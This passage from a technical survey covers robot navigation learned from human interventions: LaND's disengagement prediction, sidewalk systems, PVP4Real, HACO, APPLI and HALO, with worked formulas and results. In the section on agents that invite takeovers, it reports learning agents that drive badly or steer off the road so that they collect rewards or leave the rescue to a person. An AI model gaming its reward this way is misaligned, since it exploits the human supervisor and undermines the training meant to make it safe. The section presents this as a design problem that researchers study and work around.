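Suppose a parked bicycle blocks the right half of the sidewalk and the robot plans five steps ahead. (The numbers are invented.) For the path straight ahead, the network predicts 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90, which add up to 2.25. For a path that bends left, it predicts 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, which add up to 0.75. The robot picks the left-hand path, carries out the first command, takes a new image and plans again.

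Adding up the chances favours paths where a disengagement would come late. A path with a predicted chance of 0.30 at every step totals 1.50. A path with no predicted risk for four steps and 0.90 at the fifth totals 0.90, so the planner prefers it, even though it is three times as likely to end in a disengagement within the five steps. Planning again after every command usually gives the robot time to turn away, but would not help in a passage too narrow to turn in.

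The commands set only the robot's heading, so the planner cannot lower the predicted risk by stopping. Stopping is how the constrained agent on the racing maps kept its catastrophe rate so low.

### Results on new sidewalks

The training data covered 17.4 km of sidewalk in six hours and contained 1,926 disengagements, or about one every nine metres. Disengagements were this frequent partly because LaND and the two comparison methods drove the robot while still learning.

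Kahn and colleagues then tested all three methods on 2.3 km of sidewalk that was absent from the training data. LaND averaged 87.5 metres per disengagement, compared with 13.4 metres for behavioural cloning and 2.0 metres for a reinforcement learning method from Kendall and colleagues. At LaND's average, a robot would be disengaged about 26 times over the 2.3 km. A third of LaND's runs were longer than 50 metres, and one was over 400 metres. Neither of the other methods reached 50 metres on any run.

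The comparison probably understates how well cloning can work. All three methods learned from the same recordings, which mostly showed the robot's own driving rather than a skilled person's. The researchers left out everything within two metres of a disengagement, but the cloned policy was still copying mediocre driving. They also had to rebuild Kendall and colleagues' method from existing components because its source code was not available. They say they could not reproduce either rival approach perfectly.

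The test sidewalks had new layouts and scenery, but the robot and the three kinds of failure were the same as in training. LaND handled parked bicycles, dense foliage, sun glare and sharp turns where the cloned policy crashed. These results are stronger evidence about unseen environments than the apple arena results, because the places were real and the labels came from a person's judgement. They don't show whether the robot was as safe on new sidewalks as on familiar ones, because Kahn and colleagues give no figure for the finished policy on the training sidewalks.

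In a separate experiment, the robot first drove 101.2 metres per disengagement on another 1.3 km of new sidewalk. The researchers then trained the network further on data from that run, and the robot drove 218.3 metres per disengagement on the same route. Only the first figure measures performance in an unseen environment. The averages correspond to roughly 13 and 6 disengagements, so the improvement is based on few events. For a delivery robot that repeats the same routes, though, this kind of improvement may be more useful than improvement on unseen ones.

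### What the off switch does not record

The label does not record why the person stepped in. Turning into an empty driveway and driving into traffic both count as 1, so the planner treats them as equally bad. If it had to choose between them, it would pick the one with the lower predicted probability of disengagement. An operator would need separate labels to set a strict limit on one kind of failure and a loose limit on another.

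The label also depends on how quickly the person reacts. The robot covered 17.4 km in six hours, an average of 0.8 metres per second. If the person reacts one second late, the label is placed 0.8 metres too far along, which is one or two saved data points. Those points count as safe although the robot was already heading for the kerb. If the person reacts too early, safe points count as unsafe.

Monitors also differ in how much they tolerate. If half of them would switch the robot off in a given position and half would not, a network trained on all their data will predict an intermediate chance of a switch-off. It would predict the same chance if all the monitors agreed on the danger but the robot only sometimes hit the obstacle. Kahn and colleagues don't examine late reactions or differences between monitors.

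*RLIF* (2023), a later paper that uses interventions as the reward signal for reinforcement learning, addresses part of this problem. It assumes that real experts will be imperfect at deciding when to step in, and tests several simulated strategies, including one where experts intervene over even slightly poor actions. The paper notes that its model of intervention may not match real human behaviour, and adds a test in which a person supervises a real robot inserting a peg.

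*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) considers a plain emergency stop and does not assume that the person follows a particular, highly informative strategy. Its method combines the stop signal with a prior policy, which can supply information that the stops lack. According to the paper, a robot that learns only by copying what people do after they take over may learn to correct mistakes instead of avoiding them.

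### Hazards the robot never gets close to

A careful monitor keeps the robot well away from the worst hazards, so the data contain little about them. For example, if the monitor always switches the robot off five metres from a flight of steps, the training images show the steps only from a distance, where they fill a small part of a picture 96 pixels high. The robot may learn to turn away at five metres but still have no useful experience to draw on when it rounds a corner in a new place and finds steps one metre ahead.

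Other hazards are missing from the data because people choose the routes. The routes had no junctions, so the robot could not learn to cross a road. Parked bicycles, kerbs and driveways are better represented, since a slow robot can reach them without much harm.

Kahn and colleagues have no direct reply to this objection. They argue that the monitor makes learning in the real world safe, whereas some earlier methods assume that catastrophic failures are acceptable. They also show that the robot improves as it gathers more data, but more data will not help with a hazard that the monitor always keeps the robot away from. The extra "off" labels after each disengagement don't help either, because they come with random commands and no new images. The researchers admit that constant monitoring is tedious and costly, and suggest that a robot could ask for a monitor when it is uncertain. However,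 a network can be wrongly confident about something it has never seen, so the robot might not ask.

One remedy is to create the missing views artificially. He, Ma and colleagues did this in *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026), using about 50 hours of recordings in which people remotely drove delivery robots for the company Coco. Such recordings rarely show a robot recovering from a mistake, so the researchers estimated the depth of each scene, built a coloured 3D model from it, and calculated what the camera would have seen if the robot had drifted off its path. They paired each of these views with a path back to safety.

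Adding these examples reduced the error in the predicted position one second ahead by about 29% on artificially disturbed recordings. The test disturbances came from the same procedure as the training examples, so this is weak evidence about real near-misses. On a real 400-metre route, the full system, MIMIC, needed 4 interventions. An earlier model, CityWalker, needed 19, or 11 after retraining on the same recordings. The method can show a robot views from places where no one drove it, but only if the hazard is visible somewhere in the original recording.

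### A sidewalk robot trained in simulation

In *Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments*, Sorokin, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot's policy in simulation, so mistakes during training caused no real accidents. No person gave feedback on its navigation. The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train a "teacher" policy, which saw a simplified model of Helsinki's streets from above, with walkable ground and obstacles marked. It earned 10 points for reaching its goal and lost 10 for hitting an obstacle, leaving the sidewalk or running out of time. Smaller terms rewarded progress and discouraged idling.

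A "student" policy then learned to copy the teacher in a more realistic simulator, using only the kinds of sensor data the real robot would have. The researchers trained it with DAgger, using the teacher in place of the human expert. The policy learned without human demonstrations or takeovers, although people designed the reward, and the network that recognised walkable ground learned partly from 2,975 real street photographs.

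The robot walked 3.2 km along six routes in Atlanta and avoided 17 of 19 obstacles, some of which were supervisors who deliberately walked in front of it. It clipped a bin and a narrow pole, but neither collision required a takeover. The average distance between interventions ranged from 31 to 198 metres by route, and the longest uninterrupted stretch was 320 metres. People took over when the robot came too close to someone or was about to crash, when it left the sidewalk and did not return, and whenever it had to cross a road. These figures are not directly comparable with LaND's, because the robot also carried a laser scanner, followed GPS waypoints and had different rules for takeovers.

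Driveways were a main cause of takeovers. The simulator had no driveways, and the robot often mistook them for the sidewalk and followed them. LaND had labels for this mistake because its monitor switched the robot off whenever it turned into a driveway. A person on a real street can react to a hazard that a simulator's designers forgot, provided the robot meets it during training.

Sorokin and colleagues also found that success in simulation did not reliably predict success outdoors. They compared three versions of the student on a 15-metre obstacle course in a park. The version that used raw colour images succeeded in 73% of simulated validation runs but only 25% of real ones. A version that used the recognition network's final labels succeeded in 63% of simulated runs and 7% of real ones. The version they chose used that network's internal features instead of its labels, and succeeded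 in 78% of simulated runs and 83% of real ones. All three had trained in the same simulator, so how a policy represents its camera images can determine whether its safe behaviour carries over.

### Sidewalk systems in 2025 and 2026

LaND and the Atlanta robot are early examples of learned sidewalk navigation. Newer systems train on far more data and get more information from people than a single off signal. *CREStE* (2025) used the same model of wheeled robot as LaND. It learns from human driving and from people who mark unacceptable alternative paths in recorded scenes. Its tests covered two locations from the training data and four new ones. On a further test along a new 2 km route, the robot needed only one intervention.

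He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Alignment*, pretrained a policy called FlowPilot on recorded navigation, including 300 hours of people remotely driving 281 sidewalk robots. They then adjusted it using human interventions, recording both what the robot had planned and what the person did instead. On 16 real routes totaling about 2.8 km, the adjusted policy needed 52.1% fewer interventions per unit of distance. This tests human feedback more directly than LaND did, because it compares the same policy before and after the adjustment.

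The effect was less uniform in simulation, where a planning program took over instead of a person and the test scenes were separate from the training scenes. The adjustment raised the success rate from 42% to 55% and lowered the collision rate from 43% to 31%, but the robot left the sidewalk in 14% of runs, up from 1%. A single count of disengagements would not have shown that one hazard fell while the other rose. In crowded real scenes, FlowPilot sometimes stopped and stayed stuck until a person intervened.

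*WayTrace* (Patel, Frey and colleagues, 2026) follows the Atlanta robot's approach more closely than LaND's. A vision-language model turns directions from a web map into short instructions, a second model draws a path in the camera image, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation steers the robot around obstacles. In Zurich, a robot with legs and wheels completed three missions of 248 to 426 metres without an intervention and a fourth of 1.37 km with two. Across all four missions, it needed two interventions in about 2.35 km, whereas LaND would have needed about 26 over a similar distance.

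Much of that difference is probably real progress, but the two counts don't measure the same thing. The operator paused the Zurich robot at one crossing to check for a tram, and Patel and colleagues did not count this as an intervention because the robot's instructions and path stayed the same. On the same mission, the robot stepped onto the road beside a crosswalk and moved onto the crosswalk only partway across, yet the mission counts as fully autonomous. *SidewalkBench* (2026), a simulated benchmark, notes that real sidewalk tests have been small, which makes it hard to judge whether such systems are ready for deployment.

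## Learning from takeovers: PVP4Real and APPLI

A takeover gives the learner more information than LaND's off switch, because it pairs a rejected action with a preferred one for the same camera view. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) used this information to train a delivery robot within 15 minutes to drive along a corridor. Their method, PVP4Real, learns a policy from scratch, while APPLI, an older system, uses takeovers to retune a conventional planner. APPLI learned from only four takeovers, and its developers then tested it in 300 unseen simulated environments.

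PVP4Real combines ideas from several earlier methods. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) let the person decide when to take over and trained the policy to copy only the person's actions. Two projects from the same year trained drones. Goecks and colleagues' landing drone succeeded in 90% of tests after 20 episodes of demonstrations and takeovers, compared with 76% with demonstrations alone. *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) combined copying with a penalty for every step on which the expert had control. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) presented HACO, which learned the value of actions from takeovers, without a programmed reward. Its successor PVP, from *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy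 Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025), gave these values fixed targets of +1 and −1. PVP4Real adds HG-DAgger's direct copying to PVP and applies the result to real robots.

### Three signals from one takeover

During training, the robot chooses an action five times a second while a person watches, holding a joystick. The software records the observation s and the robot's proposed action aₙ. When the person takes over, the software also records their action aₕ and sends only aₕ to the motors.

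The first signal is the person's action. The policy π learns to copy it by minimising

copy loss = −average of log π(aₕ | s)

over the takeover steps. This loss falls as the policy makes the person's action more likely.

Copying ignores the fact that the person rejected the robot's proposal. PVP4Real therefore trains a second network, Q, which gives a value to each action in each situation. On takeover steps it minimises

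label loss = average of [(Q(s, aₕ) − 1)² + (Q(s, aₙ) + 1)²]

The loss is zero when the person's action has a value of +1 and the overridden action has a value of −1.

The third signal comes from the steps on which nobody intervened. The robot's actions there were presumably acceptable, but copying them is risky, because the last few before a takeover may have caused the trouble. An earlier method that did copy them needed a carefully tuned setting to decide which ones to trust. PVP4Real instead spreads the values from labelled steps to unlabelled ones by temporal-difference learning, in which the value of one step has to agree with the value of the next:

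spread loss = average of (Q(s, a) − γ max Q̂(s′, a′))²

Here a is the action the robot carried out, s′ is the observation that followed, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available at s′. The discount γ is slightly below 1, and Q̂ is a slowly updated copy of Q that keeps the target steady. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds a reward to the second term. Without one, a value of zero everywhere would satisfy this equation, so all information about what is good or bad comes from the takeover labels.

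The value network minimises the sum of the label loss and the spread loss. The policy minimises

policy loss = copy loss − average of Q(s, π(s))

where π(s) is the action the policy itself would choose. Training therefore moves the policy towards the person's actions and towards actions with a high value.

Takeovers become rarer as the robot improves, so the software draws half of each training batch from takeover steps. PVP balances its batches the same way. Peng and colleagues found that PVP agents in a simulated town completed 73% of their routes with balancing and 33% without it. Agents trained without balancing sometimes failed to pull away at the start of a run, even though the person had shown them how several times, because pulling away takes up only a few steps of the data.

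### A value passing backwards

Suppose the robot is heading for a box, and γ is 0.9. (The numbers are invented.) The person doesn't intervene during steps 1 to 3. At step 4 the robot would drive straight on, but the person takes over and steers left. Steering left at step 4 now has a value of +1, and driving on has a value of −1.

Step 3 has no label, but it led to a situation where the best action has a value of 1, so step 3 gets a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Step 2 then gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and step 1 gets about 0.73. If the robot could also have turned into an alcove at step 2, where the best action has a value of only 0.3, that turn would get a value of 0.27. This difference pushes the policy toward the corridor at step 2, even though nobody gave feedback on that step.

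In this example, only the positive label propagates to earlier steps. The maximum at step 4 selects the person's action, so the −1 doesn't affect earlier steps, where driving towards the box still gets a high value. The robot learns to turn at step 4 but not to keep its distance before then. That is fine for a box it can still steer around, but near a staircase the person would have to take over early enough for the turn to be safe.

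In practice, a network cannot check every possible steering command to find the maximum, so TD3, the algorithm that PVP extends for tasks like driving, uses the action the policy would currently choose. While the policy would still drive straight on, step 3 receives −0.9 instead of 0.9, and the sign changes once the policy has learned the turn.

Spreading the values made a large difference in simulated driving. PVP agents reached their destination in 86% of runs in scenes they had not trained on. A version that learned only from the labelled steps did so in 22%, although the 22% figure comes from a single training run.

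### Agents that invite takeovers

Peng and colleagues explain why it doesn't work to simply reward the agent with +1 for the person's actions and −1 for the overridden ones. To learn from a reward, the algorithm needs a record of what happened after the action. The overridden action was never carried out, and trying it could cause the accident the person has just prevented. This leaves only the +1 rewards, which an agent can collect by driving badly until the person takes over. In a preliminary experiment of this kind, the policy learned nothing useful however much people intervened.

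HACO had a related problem even though it used values. Its value network describes the person and the agent driving together, so an agent near the edge of the road can score well by steering off it and leaving the person to rescue the car. Li and colleagues therefore charge the agent a cost at the first step of each takeover:

cost = 1 − cos(angle between aₙ and aₕ)

Each action is a vector with two components, steering and acceleration. The cost is 0 if the agent's and the person's vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. A fixed cost of 1 per takeover worked less well. People react late, so the agent may already be correcting its mistake when they take over, and a fixed cost would penalise the correction. However, the formula ignores the length of the vectors, so the cost is zero if the agent brakes gently where the person brakes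 hard and neither steers.

Penalising takeovers can also produce an agent that is safe only while someone is ready to take over. In the 2018 drone project, Wang and colleagues trained one version only to avoid takeovers, and its policy learned nothing from the expert's actions during them. It often stayed out of danger but had no training in how to recover. It performed acceptably in simulation while the expert could step in. Without the expert, it collided in 42% of test flights, compared with 22.5% for a drone trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. When the drone also learned to copy the expert's actions during takeovers, its collision rate fell to zero.

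PVP4Real's copy loss provides that training. It also partly protects the method from a badly trained value network, because it keeps the policy close to what people did.

### Seven minutes in a corridor

The main test of PVP4Real with camera images took place in a corridor about 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. A four-wheeled delivery robot from Coco Robotics received colour and depth images from the past second, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It had no map and no information about its location. During training, obstacles stood in random positions and people walked along different routes, sometimes straight into the robot's path.

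Training took 2,000 steps, or about 7 minutes of supervision. Peng and colleagues also trained a policy by behavioural cloning on about 2,000 steps of human driving. They tested both policies on four sub-tasks, with 20 trials of each.

| Sub-task | PVP4Real | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Driving down the empty corridor | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Passing a fixed obstacle | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Passing a walking person | 0.90 | 0.45 |
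| Emergency stop | 1.00 | 0.60 |

In the emergency test, a person suddenly stepped in front of the robot and left after two seconds. The robot had to stop at once and then drive on. In every sub-task, a trial failed if the robot hit something or got stuck, so the success rates combine safety with progress. PVP4Real failed three times with fixed obstacles and twice with walking people, but the table does not show how many of these failures were collisions. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are too few to rule out an occasional failure.

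The cloned policy tended to get stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall, and it made unnecessary emergency stops. Peng and colleagues suspect that it had learned to respond to irrelevant image details that change with the lighting. Drift could also explain why it got stuck at walls, and takeovers provide examples of how to turn away.

The comparison does not show which part of PVP4Real made it succeed, because the researchers ran neither HG-DAgger nor a version without the value network on the robot. Much of the advantage over cloning may come from the takeover data itself, which a simpler method might also have used well.

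A second task gives some evidence about unfamiliar situations. The delivery robot and a four-legged robot each learned to follow a person around an empty car park, using only the position and size of a box that other software had drawn around the person in the image. In one test, the person immediately walked off at a right angle, which nobody had done during training. The four-legged robot kept up in all 20 trials after PVP4Real training and in none after cloning. Takeovers had shown it what to do when the person was about to leave the picture, which was missing from the careful demonstrations used for cloning. The person's behaviour was new in this test, but each robot had trained on the same task with its own camera, and its input never included the background.

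### Held-out driving scenes and a drone

Peng and colleagues describe one corridor, with varied obstacles and people, and do not report testing the trained robot in another. All 2,000 training steps took place with the same walls, floor and lighting. If those change, the weakness that Peng and colleagues suspect in the cloned policy could also affect PVP4Real. The corridor results are good evidence that a robot can learn quickly and safely in the place where it will be used, but they do not test whether what it learns carries over to an unseen environment.

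Peng and colleagues tested PVP4Real on new layouts in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates its own roads. The agent trained in 50 scenes and drove in 50 others. It completed more runs than HACO and needed fewer takeovers than PVP. However, it received its own state, route and surroundings as numbers, so it did not have to recognise anything in an image.

That experiment also used a program in place of a person. The program had been trained on 20 million steps of driving, and it took over whenever it would have had less than a 5% chance of choosing the agent's action. It therefore reacted to unusual actions whether or not they were dangerous. Unlike a person, it didn't get tired or look away. It crashed in about 10% of its own runs, so it was not especially safe itself.

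The corridor experiment combined images with human takeovers but did not test in a new place. The driving experiment did, but it used neither images nor human takeovers. Real people had already trained PVP4Real's predecessor, PVP, in 50 MetaDrive scenes, and it then drove alone in 50 others, but also without images. PVP's test in the simulated town used images of the road from above, but the agents trained and drove in the same town.

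The 2018 drone came closer to a full test. It used depth images from a stereo camera, ultrasonic readings, its velocity and the direction to the goal. In simulation, it trained on 90 random arrangements of walls and buckets, then flew in 10 new ones without colliding, as described above. The expert was a program, but it had learned when to intervene from 50,000 frames of flights supervised by people. Wang and colleagues discarded the roughly 5% of training flights in which the drone crashed despite the expert.

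A human operator then supervised a real drone among foam pillars, and the researchers built two extra layouts for testing. The share of time under human control fell substantially during training, though not to the level reached in simulation, which was below 1%. This test combined images, human takeovers and new layouts. But the operator stayed ready to intervene because flying without one was too dangerous, so the results show how often the drone needed help, not how often it would have crashed. The drone's policy had also been trained earlier in simulation and on 100,000 frames of human flying, so it didn't learn from takeovers alone.

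### Crashes during training and afterwards

The PVP driving experiment lets us consider separately whether takeovers make training safe and whether they make the finished policy safe. The agents that people trained with a keyboard crashed about 77 times during 40,000 steps of training. TD3, which learned by trial and error with a penalty for collisions, crashed about 1,740 times over a million steps. The rates are similar, at 1.9 and 1.7 crashes per thousand steps respectively. The human-trained agents therefore had fewer crashes mainly because they needed one twenty-fifth as many steps, although TD3's average includes a long period after it had learned to drive.

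In the 50 new scenes, the PVP agents reached their destination in 86% of runs, compared with 70% for the TD3 agents. They also crashed more, averaging 0.90 crashes per run, compared with 0.47 for TD3 and 0.39 for the human demonstrations. (In this benchmark a crash does not end the run.) If the aim is to keep crashes below a limit, the agents that learned from people did worse than TD3. Peng and colleagues present the result as evidence that PVP generalises, which is fair for reaching the destination. They report the best saved version of each policy, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

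Training safety depends on the person. Peng and colleagues derive a bound on the expected number of unwanted actions during training, with later ones counting less:

violations ≤ (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

Here κ is the chance at each step that the agent does something unwanted and the person lets it pass, ε is the chance that the person's own action is unwanted, and ψ is the share of steps on which the person has control. If κ is 0.001, ε is 0.01, ψ is 0.3 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 0.4. If a tired supervisor misses ten times as many errors, so that κ is 0.01, the bound rises to 1.3. The bound covers only the supervised period and does not apply once the agent acts on its own.

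The agent's behaviour can also make supervision harder. When Peng and colleagues added randomness to its actions, it swerved so often that people struggled to react when it suddenly turned towards the side of the road. In the simulated town, this version used nearly twice as many steps of human driving as the usual one and succeeded in 20% of runs instead of 73%. Agents commonly explore by making small random changes to their actions, but with a human supervisor this can make training less effective and less safe.

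### Measuring doubt

After training, nobody may be there to take over, so the robot needs another way to handle situations it has not learned. Kelly and colleagues used takeovers to estimate when the robot is in such a situation. HG-DAgger trains several networks on the same task and measures how much their proposed actions differ. This disagreement, called doubt, tends to be high where there is little training data. The software records the doubt at every takeover and averages the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. For example, if the last two of eight takeovers happened at doubts of 0.30 and 0.34, the threshold is 0.32.

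In a simulation where a car had to weave between parked vehicles, the finished policy had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from positions below the threshold and 7.5 when it started above it. The threshold, which people had set by taking over when they felt they had to, therefore identified risky situations. But the car received seven numbers, such as its speed and the distance to the next obstacle, and the test used the same kind of road as the training. It is harder to know whether disagreement between networks would also rise reliably when a camera image is unfamiliar.

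Kelly and colleagues suggested that a car could hand control to a more cautious program when doubt is high, but left this for later work.

### APPLI: four takeovers and a default

*APPLI* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) builds a fallback of this kind around a conventional planner. The planner considers a range of speeds and turns, scores them by hand-written rules, and carries out the best one. Its behaviour depends on settings such as the top speed, the number of movements it considers and the padding it adds around obstacles. The default settings work in most places, but they can leave the robot stuck in a tight gap or moving very slowly across an open area.

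One of the researchers followed the robot, the same model as LaND's, around an obstacle course and intervened four times, twice when the planner could find no way forward and twice when it was driving too slowly or jerkily. Each time, the researcher drove the robot back to where the problem had begun and showed it a better way through. The recordings therefore show how to avoid the problem, whereas an ordinary takeover often shows only how to recover from it. A supervisor could not drive the robot back like this in traffic, and the researchers name learning without this step as future work.

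For each intervention i, APPLI searches for the settings θᵢ that would have made the planner act most like the person:

θᵢ = the θ that minimises Σ ‖a − G(x; θ)‖²

Here, a is the person's action, x is the sensor data and G(x; θ) is the action the planner would take with settings θ. The sum runs over the steps of the intervention, and errors in speed and turning have separate weights.

For one tight gap, the search lowered the top speed from 0.50 to 0.26 metres per second and cut the padding around obstacles from 30 centimetres to 2. For an open area, it raised the top speed to 1.91 metres per second. Either group of settings could be dangerous in the wrong place. For example, a robot that used the open-area settings in a narrow passage would be allowed to drive at almost four times the default top speed.

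APPLI therefore trains a classifier to recognise which of the four situations the robot is in and to estimate how confident that prediction is. At each step, the classifier votes for the settings learned for that situation if its confidence is at least 0.8, and for the default settings otherwise. The robot uses whichever settings won the most votes over the last few steps, so a single misreading doesn't change its behaviour. Wang and colleagues argue that, at worst, the robot falls back on the default planner, but this is true only if the classifier's confidence is low whenever the learned settings are unsuitable.

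### 300 new layouts without a camera

On a second physical course that the robot had not seen, the default planner took 109 seconds on average. With settings from all four interventions and the confidence check, the average fell to 59 seconds, or 46% less. With settings from only the two interventions where the planner had found no way forward, the average was 71 seconds. Each average covers five runs and counts a run where the robot got stuck as 200 seconds, so a few failures can account for much of the default planner's average.

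The simulated test was far larger. Wang and colleagues ran the default planner and six versions of APPLI 12 times each in each of 300 new environments, for a total of 25,200 trials. They then tested whether the difference in travel time was statistically significant in each environment. "Stuck" in the table refers to the two interventions where the planner had found no way forward.

| Feedback | Confidence check | Faster than default | Slower than default |
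|---|---|---|---|
| Two "stuck" interventions | yes | 6% | 4% |
| Two "stuck" interventions | no | 10% | 50% |
| All four interventions | yes | 44% | 3% |
| All four interventions | no | 47% | 5% |
| Full demonstration | yes | 33% | 7% |
| Full demonstration | no | 40% | 7% |

The percentages are shares of the 300 environments and don't show how many seconds the robot saved. At the significance level the researchers used, chance alone would produce a significant difference in about 5% of environments. So the 3% in which the full system was slower isn't a concern, and the 6% in the first row is little evidence of a benefit.

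The fallback helped when there was little feedback. With only two interventions and no confidence check, the robot had to use everywhere the settings meant for tight gaps, and it was slower than the default planner in half of the environments. The check cut that share to 4%. With all four interventions, the check made almost no difference because the classifier was usually confident.

Extra demonstrations did not help. Where the default planner already drove well, the person sometimes drove more cautiously, and the robot then learned settings that made it slower. Asking people to step in only when something is wrong can therefore reduce their work and produce data that makes the robot faster. The trials measured travel time, with a 50-second cut-off for a robot that got stuck, but they do not show whether the learned settings caused more or fewer collisions.

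APPLI also used a laser scanner instead of a camera, which gave its robot 720 distance readings across a 270-degree field of view. The scan does not record colour, texture or shadows, so the 300 environments test new layouts but not new appearances. This makes the result easier to interpret but less relevant to a robot that relies on images. Such a robot would need a safe fallback and a confidence measure that still works when the floor or the lighting is new. APPLI's default planner could already get around most obstacles using the laser readings, but a robot with only a learned camera policy might have no better default than to stop.

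## Ranking possible actions in recorded scenes: HALO

Learning from takeovers requires a person beside the robot throughout training. Annotators can instead work at a desk, using existing recordings of people driving robots. In *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) asked annotators five yes-or-no questions about pictures from a robot's camera, such as whether the robot could turn left. They used the answers to train a reward model that scores any movement in any picture. They then trained a policy on these scores and tested it on a type of robot absent from the training data.

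### The campus recordings

Most of the pictures come from SCAND, which Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) describe in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*. Four people used a joystick to drive two robots around the University of Texas campus in Austin. One was a wheeled Jackal, the model LaND used, and the other was Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. The driver walked about two metres behind the robot at busy times, including near the stadium on two football game days. The 138 recordings total 8.7 hours and 40 km, and contain camera images, laser scans and joystick commands.

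The drivers tried to be considerate towards pedestrians, which can be done in more than one way. Karnan and colleagues trained a network to tell two of the drivers apart on the same route from ten seconds of data, and it was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A recorded action is therefore one of several acceptable choices, and a policy that treats every other action as a mistake wrongly rejects the rest.

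Copying the recordings worked in simple encounters. Fourteen people met a Spot robot trained by behavioural cloning on SCAND and rated how safe they felt at 4.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.9 for a conventional planner. However, that robot relied on laser scans, and the ratings don't measure how often it would hit something. Karnan and colleagues also warn that some kinds of encounter are rare in the data (blind corners are labelled only six times) and that the driving reflects local habits such as keeping to the right.

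SCAND records what the drivers did but not how good each action was. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) lists the lack of reward records among SCAND's weaknesses. HALO's annotations supply the missing reward records.

### Why careful driving says little about danger

A demonstration shows a safe path but not which alternatives were dangerous. A reward model trained only on good driving can fit its data by giving every action a high score, so it also needs examples of actions that deserve a low score.

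Adding recordings of failures can also make a policy worse. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated robot that used a laser scanner. A trained program drove the robot instead of a person, and a tenth of the 200,000 recorded steps came from runs that ended in a collision. The policies were trained by offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from a fixed set of recordings. A policy trained on the successful runs alone collided in 12.3% of tests across three rooms. Simply mixing in the collision runs raised the rate to 14.8%.

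It fell to 10.9% when they used the collision runs only to train the networks that estimate how good a situation or action is, and trained the policy on successful runs. A run that ends in a crash shows what to avoid but not what to do instead. The differences are small compared with the variation between repeated trials. In the best version, collision runs also made up only 1.5% of each batch for those networks, well below their share of the recordings, so keeping them out of the policy's training may not explain the whole gain.

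The training data came from only one of the three rooms. The best policy collided in 4.7% of tests in that room and 25.3% in the harder of the two new rooms, about five times as often. Without collision data in training, the rate in the harder room was 27.4%, so the collision data may have helped a little there.

Seneviratne and colleagues deliberately collected unsafe examples. They annotated 25 SCAND recordings (about 107,000 frames) and added 116 new scenes (about 33,000 frames) recorded with a legged robot. About 100 of the new scenes are short clips that stop before a collision or another unsafe outcome, so the camera recorded the approach without the robot having to crash. LaND's data lacked such views wherever a careful monitor had switched the robot off early. However, staged clips can include only hazards that the researchers thought of and could approach safely.

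### Five questions about one picture

For each frame, the annotator answers five questions:

1. Can the robot turn left?
2. Can it turn right?
3. Can it slow down?
4. Can it speed up?
5. Is it in immediate danger or behaving poorly?

Annotators could keep the same answers as they moved through the frames, and entered new ones when the scene changed significantly, such as when a pedestrian appeared. The 140,000 frames therefore represent far fewer than 140,000 separate judgements.

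The answers modify a *reference action*, a speed v* and a turning rate ω* that normally match what the driver did. If the annotator answers yes to the fifth question, a corrective action replaces it, typically a lower speed with a sharp turn. A clip of a robot heading for a wall then becomes an example of turning away. Recorded actions can be poor even when nobody flags them, because they can reflect joystick noise and delays (*CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026).

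The software then lays out 25 possible actions around the reference, from five speeds and five turning rates. Each gets a probability that shrinks with its distance from the reference:

P(v, ω) ∝ exp(−|v − v*| / τ₁) × exp(−|ω − ω*| / τ₂)

The lower the temperatures τ₁ and τ₂, the more the probability concentrates on the reference action. If the annotator's answers favour one direction, the software sets the temperature so that this direction gets at least 95% of the probability. The formula as printed treats left and right alike, so favouring one side would require a different temperature on each side.

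Suppose the driver went straight, and the annotator says that the robot could also have turned left but not right. In this invented example, going straight might get a probability of 0.65, a gentle left 0.24, a sharp left 0.09, a gentle right 0.02 and a sharp right almost zero. The sharp left ranks above the gentle right, whereas ranking only by distance from the driver's action would put the gentle right first.

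### From a ranking to a loss

The reward model has to learn scores that reproduce this order. Write θ for the score it gives an action. The Plackett-Luce model converts the scores into the probability of a complete ranking of n actions, by filling first place, then choosing second place from the actions that remain, and so on:

P(ranking) = Π exp(θⱼ) / [exp(θⱼ) + exp(θⱼ₊₁) + … + exp(θₙ)]

Here θⱼ is the score of the action in place j, and the product Π runs over all the places.

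For example, three actions might have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the annotator's answers might rank them in that order. The exponentials of the scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The first action takes first place with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. The second then beats the third with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. Only one action remains for last place, so the ranking has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49.

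The loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability, is 0.72 in this case. If the answers had ranked the actions in the opposite order, the same scores would give a probability of 0.024 and a loss of 3.72, and training would change the scores considerably.

One ranking of 25 actions replaces 300 pairwise comparisons, which makes training more efficient. A formula rather than a person produces the ranking, using the reference action and a few yes-or-no answers, so it contains much less human judgement than its length suggests. In ReQueST's reward sketches, by contrast, a person drew the value of every frame by hand.

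### How danger enters the loss

The Plackett-Luce loss depends only on differences between scores. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probability of 0.49. The loss therefore cannot distinguish a picture in which all 25 actions are harmless from one in which all 25 end in a collision.

HALO has a scale factor that could make this distinction. It multiplies all the probabilities for a frame by λ, where k is the number of yes answers to the first four questions:

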